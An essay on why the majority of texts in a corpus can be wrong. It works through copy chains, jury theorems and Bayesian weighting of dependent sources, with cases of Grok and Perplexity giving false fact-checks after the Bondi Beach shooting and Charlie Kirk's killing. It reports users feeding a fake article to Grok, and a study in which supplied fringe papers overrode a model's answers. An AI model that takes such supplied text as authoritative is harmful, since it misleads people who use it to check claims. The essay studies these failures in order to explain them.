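# When the consensus of a text corpus diverges from the facts

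## What it means for most texts to be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that learns how writing tends to continue from a very large body of text, called its corpus, and uses what it has learned to answer questions. "Corpus" also refers to the documents a model can search while it answers. On most factual questions, one answer appears in the corpus more often than any other. This answer is the corpus consensus, and it is usually true. It can be false because outlets reprinted an early mistake, because a group planted the same story in many places, or because the facts changed after most of the writing about them appeared.

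The difference matters more now that people ask models whether claims are true. On the social network X, a user can tag its chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of such requests, cites a count of more than 1.5 million in English to Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (2026) compared the posts that users queried with Community Notes, where users write and rate notes that add context to posts, and found that demand for checks outpaces supply. So a person who asks a model about a post may have no other check available. If the model only repeats the corpus consensus, that person learns what most writers wrote, which is worth knowing but is weaker than a check against the evidence.

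### Truth, evidence, expert agreement and the majority of texts

In an invented case, a building burns down, and a news agency's wire story puts the number of dead at 12. Forty outlets reprint the story. The coroner later finds, correctly, that the fire killed 9. The corpus now holds 41 reports with the figure 12 and one with the figure 9. The 40 reprints are copies, meaning that they take their claim from an earlier report, and together with the wire story they form a single copy chain.

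Nine people had died before anyone wrote about it, and that fact never changed, but what the evidence supported did. On the first morning the wire story was the only evidence, so a reader who believed it was wrong but not unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) distinguishes being mistaken from being unreasonable, because a person who follows the evidence can still end up with a false belief when the evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Evidence* defines misleading evidence as genuine evidence for something false.

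A reasonable belief also has to fit all the evidence a person holds, so later evidence can cancel earlier evidence. Philosophers call the cancelling evidence a defeater and distinguish two kinds. The coroner's finding is a rebutting defeater because it directly supports a different answer. If the agency instead admitted that its reporter had counted three injured people among the dead, that admission would be an undercutting defeater, because the wire story would no longer be good evidence for the death toll. Since none of the 40 outlets had done its own count, the admission would also remove the support for all 41 reports at once, which a tally of texts cannot show.

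Experts often agree because the evidence is strong, but they can also agree because they have talked each other into a view. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its authors rate evidence and agreement separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets the ratings as limited, medium or robust for evidence, and low, medium or high for agreement. Evidence is generally most robust, it says, when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way. The note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, and that estimates stick too closely to earlier versions, so it suggests that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. A finding can be rated as having high agreement but limited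 evidence, and that rating would fit the press coverage on the morning after the fire.

Text also records expert agreement incompletely. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out that part of a scientist's skill is knowing what not to read, which scientists learn through long personal contact with others in the field. Little of this knowledge is written down. The researchers asked a set of models to write up an imaginary observation by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detector, of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two of the models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy system. Collins and colleagues concede that devising the question took some expertise and that ordinary discussion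 would hardly touch on it. Still, physicists would agree on the answer at once, even though the models had little text from which to learn it.

The consensus of a corpus is a fact about what people wrote. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) states that a high probability under a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. True statements can be improbable, as when someone wins the lottery, and a lie becomes probable if people repeat it a million times.

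For the fire, the four come out as follows.

| | The morning after the fire | After the coroner's finding |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | 9 dead | 9 dead |
| What the evidence supports | 12 dead, on one source | 9 dead |
| What experts agree on | No expert has examined the matter | 9 dead |
| What most texts state | 12 dead | 12 dead |

A system that counts texts answers 12 in both columns. A system that weighs evidence also answers 12 on the first morning, though it ought to do so tentatively, and changes its answer to 9 when the coroner reports. So nobody could tell the two systems apart by testing them on the first day. They differ in how they respond to a new report and in whether they take into account how each report's author learned the figure.

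### How text reaches a model's verdict

Text can affect a model's answer in two ways. Training on the text changes the model's weights, the many numbers that determine what the model writes. The system can also fetch documents containing the text when somebody asks a question.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each time the prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the weights a little. The penalty for a prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, the penalty is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. To write text, as Lopez-Paz describes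 it, the trained model estimates from what it learned in the corpus which tokens are likely to come next, and draws the next token from that estimate.

This penalty does not depend on what happened in the fire. If a model had only the 42 reports to learn from, and all of them used the same sentence, its average penalty would be smallest if it gave "12" a probability of 41/42, or about 98%. Real models learn from much more than one sentence, and they do not simply count. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. But training rewards matching the corpus, so when a model does favour the truth, the reason must be some pattern in the text.

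Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and the procedure rewards the kind they prefer. This makes answers more helpful and more polite. It can also correct facts, but only those the judges know or look up. A judge who remembers the headlines would mark "12" as correct. A related method rewards answers that pass a check. The *International AI Safety Report* gives mathematics and computer code as its typical uses, but no such ready check exists for the death toll of a fire.

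The weights also stop changing when training ends, so a model that finished training between the fire and the coroner's finding has only the figure 12. Retraining is slow and expensive, so developers connect models to the web or to databases of recent facts. In this method, called retrieval, the system searches for documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval can supply the coroner's finding to a model that wasn't trained on it, but it can also return ten of the 40 reprints and miss the finding, because there are so many more reprints to find.

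Collins and colleagues showed how far the documents can override the weights. Two physicists took about ten hours to pick ten papers on the fine structure constant, a number in atomic physics that experiments can measure but no accepted theory predicts. The papers came from viXra, an online repository of alternative views. The team uploaded them to a custom version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without changing its weights, and told it to treat them as authoritative. One test question was whether the constant can be expressed through the Madelung constant, a quantity from the physics of crystals. The ordinary chatbot replied that there is no known relationship, and two experts gave its answer 7 and 8 out of ten. The custom version replied that there is one, and both experts gave it zero.

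The demonstration took place under favourable conditions. The instructions also forbade the chatbot to compare the ten papers with mainstream physics, so the result does not show how often an ordinary web search would mislead a model. It does show that the same weights can produce opposite verdicts depending on the documents supplied. A wrong verdict may therefore come from the weights or from the documents, and correcting one may leave the other unchanged.

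### Questions that usage settles

For some questions, the majority of texts is the evidence, because there is no further fact behind how people write and speak. The clearest example is the meaning of an ordinary word, which the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, faced in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden cap, and the parties argued over whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. The court did not need to decide, because Snell's application for the policy had ruled out work on recreational equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that he had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard while the question still seemed open. His best argument for this was that courts read such words as ordinary people use them, and models learn from an enormous sample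 of ordinary people's writing. He wanted models to be one aid alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation. On reflection, he thought it was right to ask them what "landscaping" means but a mistake to ask whether a trampoline counts. He also noticed that ChatGPT, when asked about "toboggan", described the sled but left out the stocking cap that the word can mean in the American South. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) recounts how Newsom returned to the idea in *United States v. Deleon*. Lawyers have not settled the question, which Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) also takes up.

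The same sentence can raise both a question of usage and a question of fact. When a newspaper reports the casualties of a fire, whether "casualties" includes the injured is a matter of usage, and a large sample of newspapers is a good place to find out. How many people the fire killed is a matter of fact, which doesn't depend on the number most newspapers report.

### Why the majority is usually right

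On most questions the corpus consensus is correct. Waldo and Boussard argued in *GPTs and Hallucination* (2024) that people mostly use language to describe the world to one another and try to be accurate when they do, since words would otherwise be of little use. The most common way to finish a sentence therefore tends to be about as accurate as an answer from a large crowd. On their account, a model completes "grass is" with "green" because that word most often follows the phrase, not because of the colour of actual grass. They wrote that such a model gives "the most common response". The term "consensus machines" comes from a headline in The Decoder, *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds*, and does not appear in the article by Waldo and Boussard.

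Waldo and Boussard predicted that models would do well where text is plentiful and writers agree, and badly on obscure or controversial subjects. They put five prompts to four models every week for about a month in the spring of 2024. When they asked for two papers on the polarization of ferroelectrics, a specialised topic in materials science, the models produced well-formed references that were rarely correct, sometimes with real co-authors attached to papers they had not written. Both versions of ChatGPT, however, quoted Barack Obama accurately. Five prompts are very few, and developers changed most of the products during the test, so the results illustrate the hypothesis more than they test it. The results also date from 2024, and they fit a bare pretrained model better than a current system that searches the web before it answers.

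Collins and colleagues agree about science, where mainstream work dominates the internet and models' answers mostly follow it. They are less optimistic about everyday talk, where disreputable views are nearly as common as respectable ones, so developers have to train models afterwards not to follow the corpus.

Waldo and Boussard's account misses cases like the fire. It places the danger in sparse text and open controversy, which a cautious user can watch for. But 41 reports of the fire give the same death toll and nobody disputes it, so their test would treat the question as safe, even though the figure is wrong by three. Finding cases like this one requires knowing where the 41 reports got their number.

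## When agreement among texts is evidence

Forty-one reports agree that the fire killed 12 people. Agreement among many witnesses is usually a good reason to believe them, so we need to explain why it is such a poor reason here. Most of the explanation comes from work on juries and experts, some of it centuries older than language models, and it applies to texts with little change.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

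The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and adopts the answer with more votes. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right, and that the voters are independent, so learning that some of them are right does not change the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only groups of odd size, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

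For $n$ voters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If three voters are each independently right with probability $p = 0.65$, all three are right with probability 0.275 and exactly two are right with probability 0.444. The majority is therefore right about 72% of the time, more often than any one voter.

| Each voter's chance of being right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 41 voters |
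|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65% | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 0.35 | 35% | 28% | 15% | 2% |

The votes behave like tosses of a coin that favours the truth, so over many tosses the true side almost certainly comes up more than half the time. When $p$, each voter's chance of being right, is 0.35, the coin favours the false side. Adding voters then makes the group worse, and asking one person works best. People can be this bad at a particular question if their evidence is misleading, for instance when a witness who seems honest is lying.

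Voters who vote in secret and never speak to one another may still not be independent in the sense the theorem needs. If they heard the same witness or learned the same method, they tend to be right or wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this puts the theorem's two assumptions in tension. Suppose that on 80% of questions the available evidence is sound and each voter is right with probability 0.75, while on the other 20% it is misleading and each voter is right with probability 0.25. Averaged over all questions, each voter is right 65% of the time, as in the top row of the table. But a group of 41 is right on only about 80% of questions, because it almost always gets the misleading ones wrong, and a group of a million does no better. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keeps the weaker claim that larger groups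 tend to be more reliable, which is true in this example too.

### The fire by Bayes' rule

Condorcet's theorem gives the accuracy of a majority before anyone has voted. A reader of the fire reports already has the votes and wants to know what to believe. Bayes' rule answers that question, and its simplest form uses odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

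The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, stress that its denominator usually determines how strong the evidence is. Good evidence for a claim would have been unlikely to turn up if the claim were false.

For simplicity, suppose the fire killed either 12 people or 9, and both figures are equally likely at the start. If a reporter who investigates has a 0.65 probability of getting the right figure, whichever it is, one report of 12 multiplies the odds in favour of 12 by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the coroner is right with probability 0.95, the coroner's report of 9 divides those odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

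If each of the forty outlets had sent its own reporter instead of using the wire story, and the reporters had made their errors independently but all reported 12 deaths, their reports would multiply the odds by 1.86 forty times, or by about 57 billion. After dividing by 19 for the coroner, the odds would still be about 3 billion to one that 12 people died. Five such reports would be enough to outweigh the coroner, but only barely, since they would multiply the odds by about 22.

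In the actual case, nobody at the forty outlets counted the dead. They would have printed 12 whether or not it was right, so the wire story and its reprints together multiply the odds by 1.86 only once. The odds are then 19 to 1.86 in favour of the coroner, and the probability that 9 people died is about 0.91. Both calculations use the same texts and reliabilities. One gives near certainty in 12 and the other fair confidence in 9 only because they differ on how the outlets got their number.

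If forty independent reporters are each right 65% of the time, about 14 of them should get the figure wrong, and the chance that all forty would agree is about one in 30 million. When all forty do agree, either they are far more accurate than 65% or they did not work independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) uses this reasoning to build a measure. It calculates how often a panel of independent advisers would split, and calls a shortage of splits a "dissent deficit" if it remains after allowing for easy questions and unequal advisers. The paper considers a person who asks several AI models the same question, but the mathematics applies equally to jurors or sensors.

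They also show how the size of the majority matters. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the vote. If the vote is 8 to 6, the probability drops to 0.845. Six votes on each side cancel, so an 8–6 vote is exactly as strong evidence as a 2–0 vote. When the advisers are independent, the strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two sides, so a reader who looks only at which answer is ahead will often be too confident.

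Reporters who miscount independently would tend to give different numbers, such as 8, 10, 11 or 14. When many reports give the same exact figure, it is therefore either correct or has a common source. If the reports are independent, their agreement on a precise detail is stronger evidence that they are right than agreement on a yes-or-no question would be. If the detail is wrong, the agreement is also a stronger sign of copying.

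### Sources that are partly dependent

Most collections of texts fall somewhere between forty separate investigations and forty reprints. Source dependence is the degree to which reports are right or wrong together, and for numerical estimates there is a simple formula for what it costs. Suppose that $k$ sources estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two of them have correlation $r$. The average of the $k$ estimates then has variance

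$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[\,1 + (k-1)\,r\,].$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as precise:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0$ every source counts in full, and with $r = 1$ all of them together count as one. For 100 reports with $r = 0.5$, the formula gives 100/50.5, or about 1.98, so they count as about two independent reports. Another 900 reports of the same kind would raise this only to 2.00, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$. Adding one report with an unrelated error to the original 100 would raise it from 1.98 to 2.98, a larger increase than the last 99 of those reports produced together. Even a correlation of 0.1, which might be hard to notice, reduces 100 reports to the equivalent of about nine.

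Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same upper limit of $1/r$ for experts who state probabilities instead of quantities.

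The formula depends on assumptions that often fail for texts. The derivation by Kamitani and Shirakawa assumes that errors are normally distributed with equal, known variances, and that every pair of sources has the same correlation. Calculating the variance doesn't require a normal distribution, but the step from precision to the strength of evidence does. Equal correlation is the least realistic assumption for news, where two reports in one copy chain share their whole error and two from different chains may share none. Suppose that 91 of 100 reports copy one wire story and the other nine are independent. A plain average of all 100 is only as precise as 1.2 independent reports, because the wire story's error dominates the average. Counting each chain once gives the precision of ten independent reports. Much of the loss from copying therefore comes from giving every report equal weight,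 and a reader who knows which reports are copies can avoid it.

Researchers can measure how much people's errors overlap when they don't copy each other. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, showed 376 online participants 1,200 general-knowledge claims (for example, that the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s), half of which were true. Every participant rated every claim, with 20 seconds to mark how likely it was to be true, which produced 451,200 ratings. A single participant was right about 62% of the time. The majority was right about 70% of the time once ten or more people had rated a claim. Averaging the stated probabilities did better, at about 73% for ten ratings and 75% for a hundred, because it gave more weight to people who were sure. The best methods, which also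 estimated how accurate and how overconfident each participant was, reached about 83%.

A majority of separate people is therefore right more often than one of them picked at random, but the gain is much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would predict. If the participants had each been right 62% of the time and had erred independently, a majority of 11 would have been right about 80% of the time and a majority of 101 about 99%. The actual majorities did worse because most people made the same mistake on many claims. Stinson and colleagues found further evidence of this. Combining the ratings by Bayes' rule as if they were independent gave probabilities that were far too extreme, while treating them as a single body of evidence gave probabilities that were too cautious, so the ratings fell somewhere between these two cases. The participants also answered alone, and all of them had to answer.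 Authors can read one another and can choose not to write, so the majority view in texts on a disputed subject may well be less reliable.

### Followers who exercise some judgement

The formula takes the correlation as given. For two particular texts, a reader has to judge how much evidence the second adds to the first. Philosophers have debated this since Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Goldman objects to the obvious method of counting the experts on each side, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they always share his opinion, but hearing from a thousand of them is no better than hearing from him.

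Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the claim that 12 people died, $X$ the agency's report of it and $Y$ an outlet's report of it. The two reports together multiply the odds by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

The left-hand fraction is the value of the agency's report alone, and the right-hand fraction is what the outlet adds. An outlet that reprints everything from the agency contributes a factor of 1/1, which leaves the odds unchanged. An outlet that prints only 80% of the agency's stories, chosen without regard to their truth, contributes 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

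An outlet adds evidence only if it is more likely to print the agency's figure when the figure is right than when it is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen: the outlet may reach the figure independently, as a second eyewitness would, or it may start from the agency's report but check the grounds for it. If an outlet phones the fire brigade before printing, and so prints 90% of correct figures and 60% of wrong ones, its report multiplies the odds that the figure is right by 1.5. The combined value of the two reports then rises from 1.86 to about 2.8.

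Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group. Even if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to side with the majority, given what philosophers know about how each group forms its beliefs. He allows that scientists criticise one another enough for a layperson to presume some independence among them.

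Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general. He argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and he draws consequences for rumours, which were Goldman's second example. Suppose a rumour passes through ten people. If they repeat anything entertaining, the tenth retelling is no better evidence than the first. But suppose each person drops a rumour that clashes with something they know, and so passes on a true rumour with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.7. If these checks are independent, a rumour that survives all ten has had its odds of being true multiplied by $(0.9/0.7)^{10}$, or about 12. Coady is therefore right that a chain of retellings can be good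 evidence. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, though, and he was firmest that repetition adds nothing when listeners know that the spreaders are uncritical. How often real people check what they pass on remains an open question.

Coady also uses economists' work on information cascades to show what he thinks is right in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. Suppose news outlets publish in turn, each with a private tip that is right 65% of the time. If the first two print 12, a third outlet whose tip is 9 is outnumbered two to one and sensibly prints 12 as well. Every later outlet is in the same position. The corpus fills up with 12, but only the first two reports contain any information, and when two such tips agree they are wrong about 22% of the time. A majority of 41 outlets that followed their own tips would be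 wrong only about 2% of the time. Every outlet in the cascade exercised judgement sensibly, yet the later reports are worth nothing to a reader who knows the order in which they were published.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave a more radical reply in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. An onlooker who knows that all three are equally good at logic seems to have no reason to prefer the answer with two votes. Lackey replied that this depends on how Chad copied. His agreement adds support for Beth's answer if he checked her working, or at least satisfied himself that she was reliable. If he copied her blindly, it adds none, but in Lackey's view that is because blind copying is irrational and Chad is no longer Beth's equal as a thinker. She concluded that philosophers do not need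 a rule that discounts dependent opinions.

Agreement can be evidence even when one person has only checked the other's answer. Suppose Beth is right 5/6 of the time, and Chad catches half of her mistakes without ever changing a correct answer. When they agree, the probability that they are right is 10/11, or about 0.91. That is higher than the 0.83 for Beth alone, but lower than the 0.96 it would be if Chad had worked independently.

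In Barnett's counterexample to the rest, nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Two methods of telling the sex of a chicken, one by its head movements and one by its strut, are each right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn looks at a chicken's head and judges it female. Millions of people look at its strut and judge it male. They are all equally rational, and the millions may have learned their method separately, but their combined judgment is only as strong as Dawn's as evidence, so an onlooker should be undecided. Lackey's distinction cannot explain this, so a rule about dependence seems necessary. Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing if someone who knew how the parties form their opinions could have predicted it with certainty from the other opinion. The strut-watchers were certain to agree with one another before the chicken walked by, but Chad's agreement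 was not certain, provided that he might have caught an error.

This handles Lackey's other case well. If an onlooker already knows that Chad vetted Beth and found her reliable, Chad's copied answer adds nothing. The vetting is evidence, and it would be just as strong if Chad had missed the exam. Similarly, a newspaper's record of choosing good agencies is evidence that its agency is reliable, but a reader who already knows that record gets no more evidence when the newspaper prints the agency's next story.

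Barnett recognises, however, that unpredictability alone is not enough. If Chad rolls a die, copies Beth on any number from one to five and writes the opposite on a six, nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it is worthless to anyone who has seen Beth's. Barnett has to treat this as a mixture of dependence and noise. Goldman's fraction handles it directly, because Chad agrees with Beth 5/6 of the time whether she is right or wrong. It is therefore the better test for judging texts, where the question is whether this author would have written the same thing if the claim had been false.

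The same test shows that dependence can make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines two students who are each right 5/6 of the time but have such different strengths that they never make the same mistake. When they agree, they are certainly right, whereas independent students could agree on a wrong answer. Rival newspapers that look hard for each other's errors may be slightly less likely to share a mistake than newspapers that ignore each other.

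### Shared origin, shared bias and selective writing

Agreement among texts can mislead when the texts share an origin, their authors share a bias, or people with a different answer did not write.

In the fire example, the problem was that the texts shared an origin. People are bad at allowing for this even when they know about it. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) reviews experiments in which ordinary reasoners failed to see that sources drawing on the same evidence repeat one another, though they seemed better at judging the effect of a shared background. A language model trained on forty reprints of one text can likewise treat them as separate evidence.

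Texts can share a bias without sharing a source. Forty reporters could each go to the fire, count the dead for themselves, and all reach 12 because each mistook the three people on covered stretchers for dead. A search for copied text would find nothing. Pilditch and colleagues point out that shared evidence, shared background and direct conferring can all produce the same pattern of agreement, yet behave differently when circumstances change. If the agency withdrew its figure, every reprint would be undercut. If one of the forty reporters admitted misjudging the stretchers, the other reports would still count as evidence until someone asked whether those reporters had made the same mistake. A reader who knows only that the reports agree cannot tell how the agreement arose.

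The calculation is harder still when the sources also talk to each other. Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks, the standard tool for it, work well for a few sources with a known structure but cannot represent even a small social network in which people keep exchanging views. They regard this as a limit on what the networks can express, so a faster computer would not help. The numbers for the fire are reliable because the case is simple, and we shouldn't expect a similar calculation for a month of argument on social media.

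Selective writing can mislead even when every author is honest, competent and independent. Suppose that 20 research teams test a drug that has no effect, and that each test has the usual 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team finds an effect is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Suppose 20 labs test a drug that does nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and exactly one gets a positive result. That lab publishes, and the other 19 don't, because journals and readers have little interest in drugs that do nothing. The corpus now contains one paper on the drug, which reports that it works. If a test of a drug that works would come out positive 80% of the time, a reader who takes the paper at face value multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.8/0.05, which is 16. A reader who started at even odds would then think the drug is 94% likely to work.

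The reader mistakenly uses the 5% chance that one particular team would get a false positive, instead of the chance that at least one of 20 teams would. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that the same arithmetic applies to a single researcher who tries many analyses and reports the best. At a 5% false-positive rate, 14 independent attempts make at least one false positive more likely than not.

A reader who could see all 20 results would reach the opposite conclusion. A drug that worked would have produced about 16 positive results, and one positive with 19 negatives favours the view that the drug does nothing by more than 400 billion to one. The reader of the single paper needs the 19 results that nobody wrote up. Removing copies would not help, because the paper has none, and tracing the claim to its origin would only lead to a real experiment by a careful team.

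## How early errors and outdated claims become the majority text

In the invented fire example, the corpus has 41 reports of 12 deaths and one report of 9. That ratio results from the order in which people learn things and how soon they lose interest, and it doesn't require anyone to lie.

### From the first report to the correction

An agency reporter at the scene has an hour and a few shaken witnesses to estimate a death toll that the coroner will have weeks to establish. The agency publishes the figure despite its weak support, because rivals would publish first if it waited. Other outlets reprint it the same day, when readers want the story and few newsrooms have anyone to send. By the time the coroner reports, readers have lost interest. A few outlets cover the finding, and most leave their old story online unchanged.

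A small calculation shows how hard it is for the correction to catch up. Suppose that a share $a$ of the outlets that printed the error publish a new story with the correct figure, and that a share $b$ go back and change the old story. The error then survives in a share $1-b$ of the old stories, and $a+b$ texts per outlet carry the correction. The correction is in the majority only if

$$a + 2b > 1.$$

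Correcting an old story shifts the balance of texts twice as much as publishing a new one, because it removes an error as well as adding a correct text. If all forty outlets reported the coroner's finding but left their old pages unchanged, the corpus would hold 41 texts with each figure, so new stories alone could at best produce a tie. If ten outlets published a new story and five others corrected the old one, there would still be 36 texts with the figure 12 and only 16 with the figure 9.

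Corrections also tend to repeat the error. A correction to a story about a fire might read "Nine people died, not 12 as first reported," so a search for the fire and the number 12 will find it. This helps careful readers who look up the wrong figure, but a system that matches words without interpreting the sentence may count the correction as another report of 12 deaths.

### The Bondi Beach shooting

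On Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. Footage showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of them, but many social media posts misidentified him as Edward Crabtree. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) traced that name to an article on a site called The Daily, whose domain was registered on the day of the attack. The times below come from Atkinson, from the publication Indicator's examination of X users' notes about the case, and from Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025).

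| Sydney time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6.40pm | The attack begins | Atkinson |
| About 6.45pm | Al Ahmed disarms a gunman | Indicator |
| About 7.45pm | Footage of him circulates on X | Indicator |
| 9.46pm | The fake article is on X | Startup Daily |
| By about 11pm | The television network 7News has named al Ahmed | Indicator |
| 12.20am | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, posts that the Crabtree story is AI-generated disinformation | Startup Daily |
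| 12.25am | Grok tells a user that Crabtree disarmed the gunman | Startup Daily |
| The next hour or so | Grok repeats this to several users | Startup Daily |
| Later that night | Grok offers both names, then calls the Crabtree story fake | Startup Daily |
| As late as 4am | Grok still sometimes names Crabtree | Startup Daily |

For up to an hour and a quarter, then, the false name may have been the only one in circulation. A system that reported what most texts said would have been wrong during that time through no fault in its counting. But Grok's first Crabtree answer came after 7News had named the right man, and after at least one expert had exposed the article. (Indicator dates the first expert warnings even earlier, to before 11pm.)

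The false name "Edward Crabtree" probably never had a majority among news reports. Schenk (2025), in *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter*, searched Google News for the name together with "Bondi" and found only fact checks, stories that mentioned al Ahmed and a report about Grok's mistake. Schenk had published and updated this check by 9:11 the next morning. The matter was more contested on X, where Indicator found 358 Community Notes on the subject from the first three days. On the day of the attack, more than 11% of all new notes concerned al Ahmed.

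Text supplied by users seems to have misled Grok. According to Information Age, a magazine for Australian technology professionals, one user asked for the hero's real name and Grok correctly answered that it was Ahmed. A second user then gave it the text of the fake article, and Grok replied that Crabtree had tackled the gunman, that four people were dead and that the prime minister had visited him. This resembles the experiment with ten fringe physics papers, in which the supplied documents overrode the model's usual answers. Other users tried the same trick with mixed success.

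A reader who knew when the attack took place and had seen the video could have caught three mistakes in the article. Atkinson notes that it placed the attack at 2.47pm on the Saturday, a day early, and that it described Crabtree pinning the gunman to the ground, though the video shows the gunman walking away. Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting* points out that the article also put the prime minister's supposed hospital visit "on Sunday morning", hours before the shooting.

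Users corrected Grok repeatedly, and its answers gradually improved. When Information Age asked, Grok named al Ahmed and explained where the false story had come from. Admitting an error to one user does not change a model's weights, so when Grok relapsed at 4am, its answer probably depended again on whatever posts it found or the next user supplied. Startup Daily doubts that Grok's false answers spread far, since most of the people who asked already believed in Crabtree and wanted support in an argument.

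Honest reports of the attack differed on details, as separate investigations usually do. Information Age reported that 42 people were taken to hospital, Startup Daily reported 29 injured, and Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* reported a further 27 in hospital, although some of the difference may come from when and how each source counted. The BBC called al Ahmed a fruit shop owner, while the Sydney Morning Herald said he owned a tobacco shop. The Crabtree posts that Atkinson collected were much more consistent, because many were screenshots of the same article.

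### Copied errors and invented errors

Grok's Crabtree answer drew on a fake website, but other answers it gave about Bondi have no known source, and taking down the website would not have prevented them. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes Grok identifying the real footage of al Ahmed as an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree. Grok also misidentified a picture of him as one of an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and cited CNN as its source. It said another scene from the attack showed Cyclone Alfred, a storm from earlier that year, and withdrew this only when a user pressed it to look again.

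The cause of a wrong answer is sometimes unclear. Some X users claimed that an injured survivor was an actor, and Grok labelled an authentic photograph of the survivor's bloodied face "staged" or "fake". Grok may have misjudged the picture or repeated the accusation from surrounding posts.

Models may also repeat claims that were true when written but have since become outdated. A gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. A day later, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025), Perplexity's X account stated that nobody had shot him and that he was "still alive". Grok called the real video "a meme edit" and described Kirk as "fine and active as ever". Nearly everything ever written about Kirk described him as alive, which was correct until the shooting, so a model could answer this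 way even if nobody had published a falsehood. Old text is therefore a likely cause, though the reports do not establish it.

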